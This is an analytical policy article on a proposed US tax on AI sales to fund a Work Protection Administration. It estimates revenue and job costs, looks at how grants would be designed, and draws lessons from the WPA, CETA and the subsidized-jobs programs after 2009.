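Adding the companies' figures together can count the same money twice. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and books everything customers pay there as revenue, including the cloud companies' share, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $30, Anthropic still reports $100. Adding Amazon's $30 would turn $100 of spending into $130 of AI revenue. Counting sales through partners in full can make a large difference to a company's reported revenue. Axios reported in October that the $70 billion run rate newspapers had given for OpenAI in September counted them this way.

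Whether an estimate should remove this overlap depends on the final law. PRIA's description suggests that the developer and the cloud company would each owe tax on the same sale. If so, the Treasury would collect tax twice on some of the money.

Cloud companies also earn a lot from renting computers to AI developers. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. Much of that money will eventually become other companies' AI revenue. But the tax probably wouldn't apply to the rent, because renting out chips is not selling access to a model.

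Excluding foreign sales would change the estimate more. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each earn about half their revenue outside the United States. If AI sales follow the same pattern and the tax covers only sales to American customers, taxable sales fall from $200 billion to $100 billion and the tax raises $3 billion. Foreign developers' sales to American customers would add a little.

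Official estimators would then subtract roughly a quarter. They assume that an excise tax leaves businesses with less money for wages and profits, so the Treasury collects less in income and payroll taxes. An AI tax that raised $6 billion would reduce the deficit by about $4.5 billion before any spending. The trust fund would still receive the full $6 billion, because the bill sends it all of the tax. If the Work Protection Administration spent it all, the deficit would rise by about $1.5 billion.

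That standard offset may be too large for this tax in its early years. If an AI company absorbs the tax but has no taxable profit, the tax doesn't reduce its income tax bill. Ramzanali describes Anthropic as unprofitable, though the company told investors in October that it was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). Adjusted profits leave out some costs, so both descriptions can be right.

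### The cost of a job

A job under the bill would cost much more than its wage, since PRIA reports that employers would have to offer health coverage comparable to federal employees' and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. An illustrative budget for a full-time job at $25 an hour might look like this:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Wages | $52,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $4,000 |
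| Health insurance, averaged over single and family plans | $14,000 |
| Replacement staff during paid leave | $1,000 |
| Supervision, equipment and administration | $19,000 |
| Total | $90,000 |

The leave figure assumes that one employee in 12 takes the full 12 weeks each year. At $90,000 a job, $6 billion pays for about 67,000 jobs. That is 1% of the number of people now unemployed, and about 4% of the 1.7 million more who would be unemployed if the US unemployment rate rose by one percentage point. If training programs took their maximum 20% of the trust fund, the remaining $4.8 billion would pay for about 53,000 jobs.

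The number of jobs depends heavily on the kind of work. A 30-hour job at $15 an hour pays $23,400 a year and might cost $50,000 with the same health insurance and a smaller overhead, so $6 billion would pay for 120,000 of them. In housing construction, if a builder spends two dollars on land and materials for every dollar on wages and benefits, each job costs about $213,000 and $6 billion would pay for about 28,000. Some of the money spent on materials would support jobs elsewhere, for example at sawmills.

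Goldman Sachs attributes about 11,000 job losses a month to AI, so the 67,000 jobs would make up for six months of losses. To offset the seventh month's losses, the agency would need more money, because it would still be paying the people it had already hired.

### Keeping up with job losses

The example of the $60,000 worker and the $20,000 AI service shows how hard it would be to meet Casar's goal of creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. A 3% tax on the service would raise $600 a year, so it would take 150 such services to pay for one $90,000 job. If each service replaces one person, the tax would pay for one job for every 150 lost, or one for every 300 if the price of the service halves.

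Sales of AI that replaces nobody would help, because they raise revenue without adding to the number of people who need jobs. If customers bought $200,000 of AI for every worker they replaced, most of it for other purposes, the tax would raise $6,000 per replaced worker, enough to rehire one in 15.

For the country as a whole, the necessary tax rate is:

tax rate = (people who need jobs × cost per job) ÷ taxable AI sales

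Providing jobs for 1% of the labor force, or 1.7 million people, at $90,000 per job would cost $153 billion a year. The table shows what different combinations of sales and tax rates would pay for. It includes the 10% rate that Weinberg's *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* proposes as a rough match for employers' payroll taxes.

| Taxable AI sales | Tax rate | Money raised | Jobs at $90,000 each | Share of the labor force |
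|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 3% | $6 billion | 67,000 | 0.04% |
| $200 billion | 10% | $20 billion | 222,000 | 0.13% |
| $1 trillion | 3% | $30 billion | 333,000 | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | $100 billion | 1.1 million | 0.65% |
| $1 trillion | 15.3% | $153 billion | 1.7 million | 1% |
| $5.1 trillion | 3% | $153 billion | 1.7 million | 1% |

AI sales would grow from $200 billion to $1 trillion in a little over two years if they doubled every year, or in about six years if they grew 30% a year. Anthropic is clearly planning for a much larger market, since it expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which is more than it currently earns. But $5.1 trillion is about a sixth of what the US economy produces in a year.

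At today's sales, no realistic tax rate would raise enough. Raising $153 billion from $200 billion of sales would take a tax of about 77%, and sales would soon fall as customers bought less or ran open-weight models themselves, mostly avoiding the tax.

Casar's goal looks more achievable if most of the people AI replaces find other work. Wenger (2026) writes in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the think tank RAND, that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work, equivalent to about 16 million to 24 million of today's jobs. If one in ten displaced workers found no other work, providing jobs for that group would cost roughly $150 billion to $220 billion a year. A tax of between 7% and 11% on $2 trillion of taxable AI sales would cover it. Wenger expects the displacement to be worst among highly paid workers such as lawyers and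 software developers, for many of whom a $52,000 job would be a large pay cut.

If unemployment reached 10%, as Dario Amodei has warned it could, roughly 10 million more people would need work than now, and their jobs would cost $900 billion a year. That is half of the $1.8 trillion that the Congressional Budget Office expects from payroll taxes in 2026 and more than double the $404 billion it expects from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government. Raising $900 billion from $2 trillion of AI sales would require a 45% tax rate. If the bill's rates rose only in proportion to unemployment, the rate on revenue would be about 6%, and the tax would pay for 1.3 million of the 10 million jobs.

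These calculations leave out the jobs that the new employees would support by spending their wages, and the government's savings on unemployment benefits. Including both would narrow the gap of more than 8 million jobs but not close it.

### If AI sells well but replaces few people

Serena Booth argues that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs. Like Casar in his reply to DealBook, she assumes that AI sales and unemployment will rise together, which did not happen in 2026. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $81 billion at the end of October, so a 3% tax on it would have risen from $270 million a year to $2.4 billion. Unemployment fell over roughly the same period. One of Anthropic's fastest-growing products is Claude Code, a programming tool whose run rate had passed $2.5 billion by February, according to Futurum Group. A software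 company can buy such a tool to replace programmers or to write more software with the programmers it has.

Booth is right that the tax would raise little now by federal standards. Six billion dollars is about a third of 1% of payroll tax revenue. But her argument would fail if AI became a $1 trillion business that mostly helped people do their jobs. A 3% tax would then raise $30 billion a year while unemployment stayed around 4%. The Work Protection Administration could pay for 333,000 jobs, but it would compete for staff with hospitals, schools and builders. More childcare and housing might well be worth $30 billion, but Congress couldn't use mass unemployment to justify the spending.

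The tax could also raise very little when people need the money most. If competition drove the price of an AI service that replaces a claims handler down to $1,000 a year, replacing 10 million workers at that price would take $10 billion a year in AI spending. A 3% tax on that spending would raise $300 million, enough for about 3,300 jobs. Doubling the rate to 6% would pay for about 6,700.

Wenger finds that AI's effect on existing federal taxes depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies charge monopoly prices for AI. Prices matter just as much for Casar's tax. If a few AI companies can charge close to what a worker costs, their sales will be large and the tax will raise a lot. If dozens of companies sell nearly identical models at close to cost, most of the savings will go to employers and their customers, who would not pay the tax directly.

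Existing taxes would capture some of those savings. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes one Yale Budget Lab scenario in which AI raises economic growth to 3.3% a year, workers' share of income falls, and federal revenue in 2030 is $216 billion higher. That would pay for 2.4 million jobs at $90,000 each, far more than a 3% tax on $1 trillion of AI sales would fund. But Congress would have other uses for the money, since the Congressional Budget Office expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030.

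The Tax Policy Center doubts that any of the leading AI taxes would raise enough to change the path of the national debt, and it prefers higher taxes on income from capital. It cites a working paper by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who found that AI reduced future debt in every scenario they studied. The reduction was largest when workers lost their jobs to AI and the gains went to the wealthy, even though the tax system captured only a fraction of those gains. If Congress taxed those gains at ordinary income rates, federal debt would fall below its current share of the economy.

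## The Work Protection Administration and the jobs it would fund

The Work Protection Administration would be part of the Department of Labor. A county, a school district or a charity would apply to it for a grant, then employ and supervise the workers itself. The AI tax would be the agency's only source of funds, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), which covered the sponsors' press call.

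PRIA mentions a director but not who would appoint one. According to GovInfo, the government's archive of official documents, the bill cites the law on federal advisory committees, so it may give the agency an outside panel of advisers.

### From the trust fund to a home visit

The sponsors name elder care as one of the program's main purposes. A county might, for example, want to hire aides to help elderly residents wash, dress and cook at home. PRIA counts 17 permitted fields in all, including education, health, conservation and local news.

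The county can apply because it is a local government. Neither PRIA nor the sponsors list private companies as eligible applicants, although such companies build most American homes and run most home-care agencies. They could presumably take part only as contractors, if the rules let grant winners contract out the work. Only the sponsors list unions, but PRIA's "many nonprofits" may include them.

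The county might budget $65,000 a year for each aide. Wages at $18 an hour would come to $37,440 and health insurance to about $14,000. Payroll tax, leave, mileage, training and supervision would make up the rest. Twenty aides would cost $1.3 million a year.

The agency can't award that money without legal authority to spend it. PRIA says only that the bill allows "specified appropriations" from the trust fund. If the bill itself appropriates the money permanently, as the law does for Social Security benefits, the agency can spend the tax revenue as it arrives. If Congress must approve the spending each year, a budget dispute could delay the county's grant even if the trust fund is full.

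The agency would then compare the county's application with others. PRIA reports one ranking rule, a priority for permanent, full-time jobs. The county would rank well on this if it intends to keep the aides and gives them at least 30 hours a week. A plan to hire 60 people for one summer to clear brush that could fuel wildfires would presumably rank lower, even if they could start much sooner.

Competitive grants also favor places that are good at applying. A prosperous county with experienced grant writers may beat a city that has no grant writers and has just lost a call center. The main federal job-training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, avoids some of this by dividing money among the states with formulas based on their numbers of unemployed and low-income residents. Casar's tax would respond to national unemployment, but PRIA mentions no rule directing the grants to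 the places with the highest unemployment.

If the county wins the grant, it advertises the jobs, checks applicants' backgrounds, trains the people it hires and sends them on their first visits. It would presumably have to tell the agency how many people it employed, since the director must report on grants and jobs within a year of the first award and annually after that. Counting 20 aides would be easy, but working out how many jobs the grant created is much harder, because that depends on how many of the aides the county would have hired anyway.

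### What the jobs must offer

PRIA says employers must pay at least the "applicable" minimum wage. GovInfo's list of laws includes the section that sets the federal minimum, which has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Texas, Casar's home state, uses the federal figure. If no higher floor applies, a grant there could pay for a 30-hour-a-week job at $11,310 a year, far from the high-wage economy Casar described in May. Few people would take such a job when warehouses and restaurants pay more, so the market would probably push wages above this low floor.

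The Davis-Bacon Act makes contractors on most federally funded building projects pay the locally prevailing wage for each trade. GovInfo's list does not include that law. The bill may have its own wage rule for construction, or another law may impose one, but if neither does, a city could use a grant to pay builders less than the local rate.

The required health coverage and 12 weeks of paid leave are much more generous than the wage floor. The standard for the health coverage is what federal employees get, and the government typically pays about 70% of their premiums. Existing federal law guarantees 12 weeks of unpaid leave, and only to people who have worked for a year for an employer of a certain size. For a child-care worker with no insurance, the health coverage could easily be worth more than a raise of several dollars an hour.

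The bill also cites the federal law that protects private employees' right to form a union. This suggests that people in grant-funded jobs would have some protection if they organized, though neither PRIA nor Casar's office describes such protection.

A natural person, meaning a human being, must also perform the job's main duties. The county could not use its elder-care grant to buy a chatbot that phones people to ask how they are. An aide could presumably use software to write up notes after a visit, because the main duty is care, which the aide would still provide. The rule is harder to apply to office work. If a local newspaper uses a grant to hire a reporter, and AI drafts the articles that the reporter checks and corrects, people could reasonably disagree about who performs the main duties.

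### Who would get them

According to Nextgov, the agency is meant to offset layoffs linked to AI. But PRIA says only that the grants must be used to hire adults, and neither PRIA nor the sponsors' announcement mentions a priority for people who have lost their jobs. Without one, the county could fill all 20 positions with aides who already work for private agencies nearby. This is quite likely, because experienced aides need less training and the county would offer better benefits. The private agencies would then have 20 vacancies. If they filled them with unemployed people, the grant would still have helped, but if they couldn't fill them, elderly people across the county would get no more care than before.

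Other jobs bills start by defining who would be offered work. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) describes the Ready to Work Act, a Senate proposal from September by Sen. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat. It would fund temporary jobs for the roughly 2 million Americans who have been out of work longest. An earlier House bill, the *Workforce Promotion and Access Act* (2024), would have had the Labor Department make grants for job guarantee programs, which offer a job to anyone who wants one. Casar's bill would also use Labor Department grants, but as PRIA describes it, the employer would choose whom to hire.

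Giving priority to people displaced by AI would again require proving why each of them lost a job. It would be simpler to give priority to anyone receiving unemployment benefits. Congress could also use the job-training law's definition of a "dislocated worker", which broadly covers people who have been laid off and are unlikely to return to their old industry or occupation. Casar's bill cites the section containing this definition, but that section also defines dozens of other terms, and the bill may need only those that concern training.

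Any rule based on layoffs would miss many of the people for whom the evidence of harm is strongest so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs exposed to AI. A graduate who never got a first job has not been laid off and usually cannot claim unemployment benefits. Giving priority to people who have been looking for work for several months would include both the graduate and the former claims handler.

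A grant can also replace local spending. Say the county already employs 30 aides with its own money. It wins the grant for 20 more, but over the next two years leaves six of its old positions empty when people retire. The agency counts 20 new jobs, though the county employs only 14 more aides than before. Each additional job has cost about $93,000 a year instead of $65,000, and the county has money left over for roads or a tax cut.

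Federal programs commonly have rules against replacing existing workers or local funding. The job-training law forbids programs to displace current employees, and the Justice Department forbids cities to use its police-hiring grants in place of local money. Neither PRIA nor Casar's office mentions such a rule in this bill. The bill may well contain one, since the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees supports it and represents the workers a county might replace.

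The rule is hard to enforce in a recession, when local tax revenue falls. If the county was about to lay off 10 aides, a grant that keeps them employed saves 10 jobs. A strict requirement to maintain last year's local spending would disqualify the county when it most needed help. But if the agency accepts every claim that layoffs were coming, counties will have a reason to announce layoffs. The agency could compare each county's spending with that of similar counties that didn't win grants, which would at least reveal the worst cases.

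### Work that needs people

Casar told reporters that the money would go to "jobs that need doing". The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures below show median pay in May 2024 and projected average yearly openings from 2024 to 2034 for the occupations most likely to benefit.

| Job | Median pay | Usual preparation | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | $59,310 | Apprenticeship, often four years | 74,000 |
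| Construction equipment operator | $58,320 | High school diploma, then training at work or an apprenticeship | 46,000 |
| Construction laborer or helper | $46,050 | Short training at work | 149,000 |
| Home health or personal care aide | $34,900 | Short training, with 75 hours required for some jobs | 766,000 |
| Child-care worker | $32,050 | Varies by state, often a high school diploma | 160,000 |

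Most of these openings come from workers leaving, so a large number can reflect bad jobs as much as growing demand. Elder care has both. The oldest baby boomers turned 80 in 2026, and the Bureau expects employment of aides to grow 17% over the decade. Aides also leave often because the work is tiring and poorly paid. Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, pays for much of this care, so an agency can't simply raise its prices to attract staff. A grant that pays $18 an hour with full health coverage addresses this problem directly.

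The Bureau expects the number of child-care workers to fall by 3%, even though many parents can't find a place they can afford. The cost of staffing explains much of this. If state rules allow one adult to look after four infants, each family has to pay about $8,000 a year to cover a worker's $32,050 wage, before the center pays for rent, insurance or food. Doubling the worker's pay would add another $8,000 per family. Parents need more care than they can pay for, which makes child care a good candidate for public money.

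Housing is different because workers are only one of the things in short supply. Estimates of the national housing shortage range from about 1.5 million homes to more than 5 million. Local zoning rules, land prices and interest rates also limit construction, and a grant to hire carpenters changes none of them. When the building industry is busy, the new employer would also compete with private builders for carpenters and with data-center projects for electricians. The case for the grants is much stronger in a housing slump. American construction lost about 2 million jobs after 2006, and public projects could have employed many of the workers who lost them at work they already knew.

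In 2025, the American Society of Civil Engineers estimated a ten-year infrastructure funding shortfall of $3.7 trillion. Its members would get much of the work if Congress agreed to fund it. If the agency spent $6 billion a year entirely on infrastructure, it would cover 1.6% of the shortfall. Small repairs would employ more people per dollar than large projects, because a crew patching sidewalks needs little besides concrete and a truck.

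### Could an office worker do them?

The tax is meant for a future in which AI replaces office workers, but most of the jobs in the table involve lifting, climbing or physically caring for people. For many people, the pay would be a bigger obstacle than the training. In May 2024, the median customer service representative earned $42,830, the median claims adjuster $76,790 and the median software developer $133,080. Becoming a home care aide at the median wage would cut their pay by about 19%, 55% and 74%, respectively.

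Elder care may therefore be a realistic choice for a former call center worker, especially if the old job had poor insurance, but a former software developer with a mortgage would probably keep looking for other work. Call center work and elder care both require patience with people who are upset or confused. Home health aides at agencies that Medicare pays need 75 hours of training, about two weeks full-time, and many personal care aides need less.

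People can also enter child care fairly quickly, although lead teachers need more education than assistants. Head Start, the federal preschool program for poor families, generally requires its classroom teachers to have at least an associate degree in early childhood education or a related subject. A laid-off office worker with a history degree could start as an assistant, at wages even lower than an aide's, and study at night.

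The construction trades pay better, but not at first. Median pay for carpenters is $59,310 a year, but a new apprentice commonly earns around half of the full wage, or about $30,000. That could still be an excellent start for a 23-year-old who couldn't find an office job, since the training leaves no student debt. It would probably suit a 52-year-old claims adjuster with a bad knee less well, because the work is physical and the apprenticeship would last until age 56.

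The best matches may be in the offices that support this work. Twenty aides need someone to schedule visits, answer worried relatives and deal with insurers, and a former claims adjuster could do that within weeks. Building departments need people to check permit applications, which might also speed up housing. But a program with 20 aides may need only one or two coordinators, and AI is getting better at scheduling and checking forms. The rule about main duties would keep people in these jobs, but a county might then be spending public money on work that software does more cheaply.

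Some of the other permitted fields suit graduates better. Schools could hire tutors, clinics could hire people to help patients find services, and newspapers could hire reporters. These jobs would still pay many former professionals less than they used to earn, but would use more of their knowledge.

Training could widen the choices. If the tax raised $6 billion, the 20% limit would allow $1.2 billion for programs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, a large addition to the roughly $3 billion a year that states now get from the law's main grants. At $5,000 per person, that would train 240,000 people, more than four for each job that the rest of the money could fund. They could find work if private employers were short of aides and electricians. In a deep slump, many would finish their courses and find no job openings, which is Casar's objection to relying on training.

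The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year, about 3% of the Bureau's budget, and the new data could help the agency decide what to teach. If the data showed that insurers in Ohio were cutting claims staff, the agency could favor applications from Ohio that needed people with claims skills. PRIA mentions no requirement that the agency use the data this way.

### Permanent jobs on a changing income

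The county's application ranks well because its jobs would be permanent, but the agency cannot count on a steady income to pay for them. If AI sales were $200 billion, the U-4 unemployment rate were 8% and the tax rates had risen in proportion, the revenue rate would be 4.8%. The tax would then raise $9.6 billion, enough for about 107,000 jobs at $90,000 each. If U-4 fell back to 5%, the same sales would raise $6 billion, enough for about 67,000 jobs, and the agency would have to stop funding about 40,000 permanent jobs.

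AI sales could grow enough to replace the lost money. They would need to rise by 60%, which takes less than two years at 30% a year. But a recession that began with a collapse in the AI industry would make the shortfall worse. If sales fell from $200 billion to $120 billion while U-4 rose to 8%, the tax would raise less than $5.8 billion. The agency would have slightly less money than before the recession and many more people asking for jobs.

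The agency could protect people already hired by setting aside the whole cost of a grant when it awards it. The county's 20 aides would need $6.5 million for five years, and a later fall in tax revenue could not reduce that amount. But hiring would start slowly. With $6 billion a year, the agency could fund only about 13,000 new five-year jobs annually at $90,000 a year each, and it would take five years to reach 67,000.

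The county could also take over the cost. The Justice Department's police grants generally cover up to 75% of a new officer's pay and benefits for three years, and the city must then keep the position for at least another year. Paying for all 20 aides would cost the county $6.50 per resident per year, which many counties could afford. Poor counties, where people may need the jobs most, would find it harder and might not apply.

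The agency could also fund permanent jobs only from what the tax would raise at its starting rates, and spend anything above that on temporary projects. In the example, $6 billion would pay for child care and elder care every year, and the extra $3.6 billion raised during high unemployment would pay for construction and repairs. Parents and elderly people would keep their help when the economy recovered, and construction crews could move to private builders as those started hiring again.

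A strict priority for permanent jobs would conflict with this arrangement. Construction work normally ends when the building is finished, so housing and infrastructure would tend to rank below care, even though the sponsors emphasize all four. The agency could count a carpenter who moves between funded sites as permanent, but it would then need a steady supply of sites.

Whether the jobs should be permanent depends on why people lost their old ones. In an ordinary recession, temporary jobs like Van Hollen's keep people employed until their industry recovers, while a permanent public job might keep them from returning to better-paid work. But if AI has permanently taken over claims handling, those jobs won't come back, and a one-year position only delays the search for other work.

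### How soon the work could start

Once the county had its award, it could advertise the care jobs, check backgrounds and complete the training in about three months. An existing child-care center with an empty, licensed classroom could start about as quickly, though a new center might need a year to find a building and pass inspections.

New housing takes much longer. A city has to acquire land, commission a design, arrange the rest of the financing and get permits before it hires most of the workers, and an apartment building then typically takes more than a year to build. A large infrastructure project that needs a full federal environmental review may wait two years or more before construction starts. Repairs are faster, and a housing authority that already owns 500 aging apartments could have crews replacing windows within a few months.

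These delays add to the time the Treasury needs to collect the tax, so they are another reason to set up the agency before a crisis. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a November 2026 paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about how quickly AI will displace people does not justify delaying policies that could help them now. Asad Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, similarly said in the sponsors' announcement that this is the right time to "design, debate, and prototype a modern WPA".

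A small agency could do a lot of that work cheaply. While unemployment was low, it could invite applications, rank them and approve the best ones in advance, with designs finished and permits obtained. A county applying for aides would already know how many it wanted and where they would train. If layoffs came, the agency would only need to release the money. Until then, it would have to keep checking the list, because permits expire and a county's needs change.

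## What earlier public job programs achieved

The US government has paid for jobs in several downturns since the 1930s, and it has often created them quickly. The WPA and the public jobs programs of the 1970s were many times larger than any program Casar's tax could fund at today's AI sales. It is less clear how many of the jobs would have existed anyway, and the evidence that they helped people find ordinary work afterwards is fairly weak.

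### The WPA

The WPA hired people directly, mostly from the relief rolls (the lists of people receiving public aid), and paid them a monthly wage based on their skills and where they lived. Local governments and other public bodies sponsored the projects and paid part of the cost. The WPA was the largest part of the Works Program, which began in the summer of 1935. By February 1936, the WPA employed more than 3 million people, according to the Works Progress Administration's *The Works Program in Review* (1936).

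The Works Progress Administration (WPA) employed about 8.5 million people over eight years, and nearly a quarter of American families depended on its wages at some point, according to its own *Final Report on the WPA Program 1935-43* (1946). Employment peaked in the 1939 fiscal year at an average of more than 3 million, or about one in 18 people in the labor force. The same share of today's labor force would be more than 9 million people.

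WPA workers built or improved 651,000 miles of roads and 125,110 buildings, and installed 24,300 miles of sewers. They also served school lunches and taught adults to read. The federal government spent $10.1 billion and local sponsors added $2.8 billion, for a total of roughly $900 per worker per year, or about $21,000 in today's prices. Jobs under Casar's bill would cost several times as much, largely because WPA workers earned an average of only $54.33 a month, about $1,300 today, and got no health insurance.

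Only one person per family could hold a WPA job, which kept out most married women whose husbands were able to work. Applicants generally had to prove they were poor. In 1939 Congress barred noncitizens and made most workers leave after 18 months. The WPA employed more than 400,000 Black workers that year, about one in seven of the total, according to the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *When the WPA Created Over 400,000 Jobs for Black Workers*. But officials in the South often dismissed Black workers at harvest time, when planters wanted cheap labor.

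Economists disagree about how the WPA affected private employment. Neumann, Fishback and Kantor (2010), in *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market*, tracked relief spending, private jobs and private earnings in 44 cities. In the First New Deal, from 1933 to 1935, private employment and earnings rose after relief spending increased, probably because people on relief spent the money locally. In the Second New Deal, when the WPA operated, private employment fell and earnings rose after work relief increased. This suggests employers had to compete with the WPA for workers, even though millions of people were unemployed. Some workers may have preferred a steady WPA job to a private one that might last only a few weeks. A 1981 study by John Wallis and Daniel Benjamin found no effect on private employment, but its data covered 1934 and 1935, mostly before the WPA began.

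Narayan's *Large-Scale Public Hiring, Wages, and Community Outcomes* compared places where the WPA paid different wages. Higher wages attracted more people to the WPA but did not reduce unemployment, so many of the extra workers had presumably left other jobs or had not been looking for work. The benefits in Casar's bill could have the same effect. Higher WPA wages also made teenage boys in WPA families less likely to leave school early.

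The agency's own officials thought the government should stop making people go on relief to get a public job, and should pay them the usual wage for the work. They also blamed much of the early confusion and waste on the lack of projects planned in advance.

### CETA and the jobs that already existed

The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 (CETA) gave state and local governments money to hire unemployed people. Congress expanded the program during the recession of the mid-1970s and again in 1977. The number of jobs rose from about 300,000 in May 1977 to 755,000 in April 1978, according to *Public Service Employment* (Cook, Adams and Rawlins, 1985). Congress abolished the jobs in 1981.

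The main complaint was that local governments used the money for posts they would have funded anyway. The clearest example in Levine's *Countercyclical Job Creation Programs of the Post-World War II Era* (2003) is a government that laid off its own employees and then rehired them with federal money. Economists call this displacement or fiscal substitution, and their estimates of it varied widely. George Johnson and James Tomola put it at zero after three months, 58% after a year and 100% after a year and a half, by which point the program would have created no additional jobs. Michael Wiseman reworked their data and found that the one-year figure could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on the assumptions.

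Cook and his coauthors used a more direct method, in which local researchers visited about 40 state and local governments up to four times between 1977 and 1980. The researchers read budgets, interviewed officials and judged whether each job would have existed without the federal money. They concluded that 18% of the jobs in July 1977 and 11% in December 1980 would have existed anyway.

Part of the difference is that the statistical studies overlooked jobs that governments passed on to nonprofits. If a city got money for 100 jobs and gave 25 of them to local charities, its own payroll could grow by only 75, and a study of city payrolls would wrongly count the other 25 as displacement. Those studies also tended to assume that city employment would have kept growing without the programs, although several of the cities with the worst finances had been cutting staff for years.

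The field study could have understated displacement. In December 1979, the researchers counted 35% of the jobs as additional because they believed the government would otherwise have cut the service. Officials had good reason to say it would have. If half of those judgments were wrong, displacement was more than 30% instead of the reported 14%.

Later estimates don't settle the matter. Ellwood and Welty, in *Public Service Employment and Mandatory Work*, concluded that careful programs can keep displacement near 25%, but that careless ones can be wasteful. For the Congressional Budget Office, McLaughlin (1981), in *Effects of Eliminating Public Service Employment*, judged that the evidence on earlier programs pointed to 50% to 60%. The difference matters a lot for Casar's bill. If the tax raised $6 billion and each job cost $90,000, the results would be:

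| Share of jobs that would have existed anyway | Additional jobs | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67,000 | $90,000 |
| 14% (Cook and colleagues, December 1979) | 57,000 | $105,000 |
| 25% (Ellwood and Welty) | 50,000 | $120,000 |
| 55% (middle of McLaughlin's range) | 30,000 | $200,000 |

Displacement also depended on who did the hiring. In December 1979 it was 7% at nonprofits, 20% at the governments in the study and 31% in rural areas, where counties often used the money for basic services. One county used it to staff an ambulance service that state law required. Favoring nonprofits might therefore help the Work Protection Administration create more jobs that would not otherwise exist. Governments still benefited from the displaced money. They used about 40% of it to avoid raising taxes and almost a quarter for other spending, and saved a similar share.

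Congress reduced displacement partly by making the workers less useful to local governments. In 1978 it limited the jobs to poorer people who had been out of work longer, held down their pay and generally limited their stay to 18 months. These changes made it harder for governments to use them as police officers or skilled technicians. Cook and colleagues found that many small governments and school districts in one suburban county left the program because the eligible people did not suit the work that needed doing.

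In 1981, about 310,000 CETA jobs cost $3.2 billion, or $10,300 each (about $38,000 in today's prices). Pay averaged about $3.70 an hour in 1980, when the federal minimum wage was $3.10. McLaughlin estimated that a third of participants found other work as soon as they left and another third within a year. Some of them stayed in essentially the same job with the local government paying, and the figures don't show how many would have found work without the program. In the long run, the federal government recovered only 7% to 14% of its spending through taxes and lower benefit payments.

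CETA did create jobs quickly. In 1983, Congress tried to match that speed with construction. It put most of a $9 billion jobs package into public works, much of it through programs that already had projects underway. According to Levine, the money still created jobs more slowly than Congress had hoped, and few of them went to unemployed people.

### Subsidized jobs after 2009

During the next deep recession, Congress created an emergency fund within Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main federal welfare program. The fund paid 80% of states' extra spending on subsidized jobs for low-income parents and young people. States could count an employer's cost of supervising a new worker toward the remaining 20%, so some states could create jobs with little or no money of their own.

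The fund spent $1.3 billion on these jobs. Farrell, Elkin and colleagues (2011), in *Subsidizing Employment Opportunities for Low-Income Families*, counted more than 250,000 placements, while the Congressional Research Service (2014) put the number of people at about 280,000. The spending came to about $5,000 per person, for much less than a year of work. About half of the placements were summer jobs for young people, and states commonly subsidized the others for three to twelve months.

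Unlike most earlier programs, many of these placed people with private companies. Most of the states set up or expanded their programs in less than a year. Some found it hard to attract people receiving unemployment benefits, who often hoped to return to their old jobs and didn't want temporary work at lower pay.

When the money ran out on September 30, 2010, many programs closed and others shrank sharply. Most of the few that kept their size had existed before the recession.

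*Stimulating Opportunity* (Roder and Elliott, 2013) evaluated some of the programs. Participants' employment and earnings improved even after the subsidy ended, mainly among those who had been out of work for more than six months, according to CLASP's *Subsidized Employment Helps Long-Term Unemployed Reconnect to Workforce*. But only Florida had a comparison group, so the gains elsewhere could have come partly from the economic recovery.

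Randomized trials of similar programs give better evidence because they use a lottery to decide who gets a job. Farrell and colleagues reviewed trials from the previous 35 years. The programs tested mostly served people with serious difficulties finding work, such as former prisoners. Employment often rose sharply at first, but in most cases the gain soon disappeared as people left the subsidized jobs. Most of the programs with longer-lasting gains served women and had close links to private employers.

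MDRC's *Can Subsidized Employment Programs Help Disadvantaged Job Seekers?* covers 13 more recent programs. The benefits to society exceeded the costs in one program and may have done so in three others, but probably none saved the government money. Grant and Cooper (2023) report in *More Lessons Learned From 50 Years of Subsidized Employment Programs* that longer placements and support services improve results. Casar's preference for permanent jobs is consistent with their point about longer placements.

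### What a job cost in the 2009 stimulus

The jobs fund was a small part of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, a large package of spending and tax cuts. Economists have estimated how much spending under the Act it took to create or save one job for one year. Because the economy would have changed even without the Act, they usually compare states that received more money with states that received less.

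States in worse economic trouble may have received more money, which could make the spending look ineffective. Wilson, in *Fiscal Spending Jobs Multipliers*, avoided this problem by using differences in funding that came from formulas based on factors such as a state's miles of federal highway. He found that $1 million created or saved about eight jobs in the first year, or $125,000 per job.

Chodorow-Reich (2019), in *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers*, reviewed studies that estimated the public spending needed to create a job. The estimates ranged from about $25,000 to $125,000, and he preferred a figure of around $50,000. That is nearly $80,000 in today's prices, slightly less than the $90,000 budgeted for a job under Casar's bill. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $90,000 covers only the cost of employing someone, while the $50,000 estimate also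 counts jobs in shops and restaurants where the new employees spent their wages and excludes jobs that would have existed anyway.

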